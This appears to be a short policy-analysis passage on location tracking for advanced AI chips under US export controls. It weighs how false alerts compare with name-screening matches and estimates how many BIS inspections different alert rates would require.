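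Companies already cope with name matches that are nearly all false, which can be read optimistically as showing that false alerts need not prevent chip tracking. That reading is right that a check can be useful even when a high share of its alerts are false. BIS now relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and its inspections to find smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so there is still plenty to find. Even if five in six of the alerts that survived repeated checks were false, those alerts would be much better leads than data centers picked at random.

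Companies cope with false name matches partly because a reviewer can clear many of them in minutes. An on-site inspection to resolve a location alert, however, may require a flight and the host government's consent. Location tracking is therefore workable only if automated checks and remote reviewers can clear nearly all false alerts before the inspection stage.

Suppose the system covers 500 data centers. If 10 percent of them have an alert each quarter that needs a visit, inspectors would make 200 visits a year, about 11 percent of the checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. If half of them do, inspectors would make 1,000, which BIS could not do without neglecting other exports or relying on outside auditors. A trial at a few dozen data centers could show which rate is more realistic.
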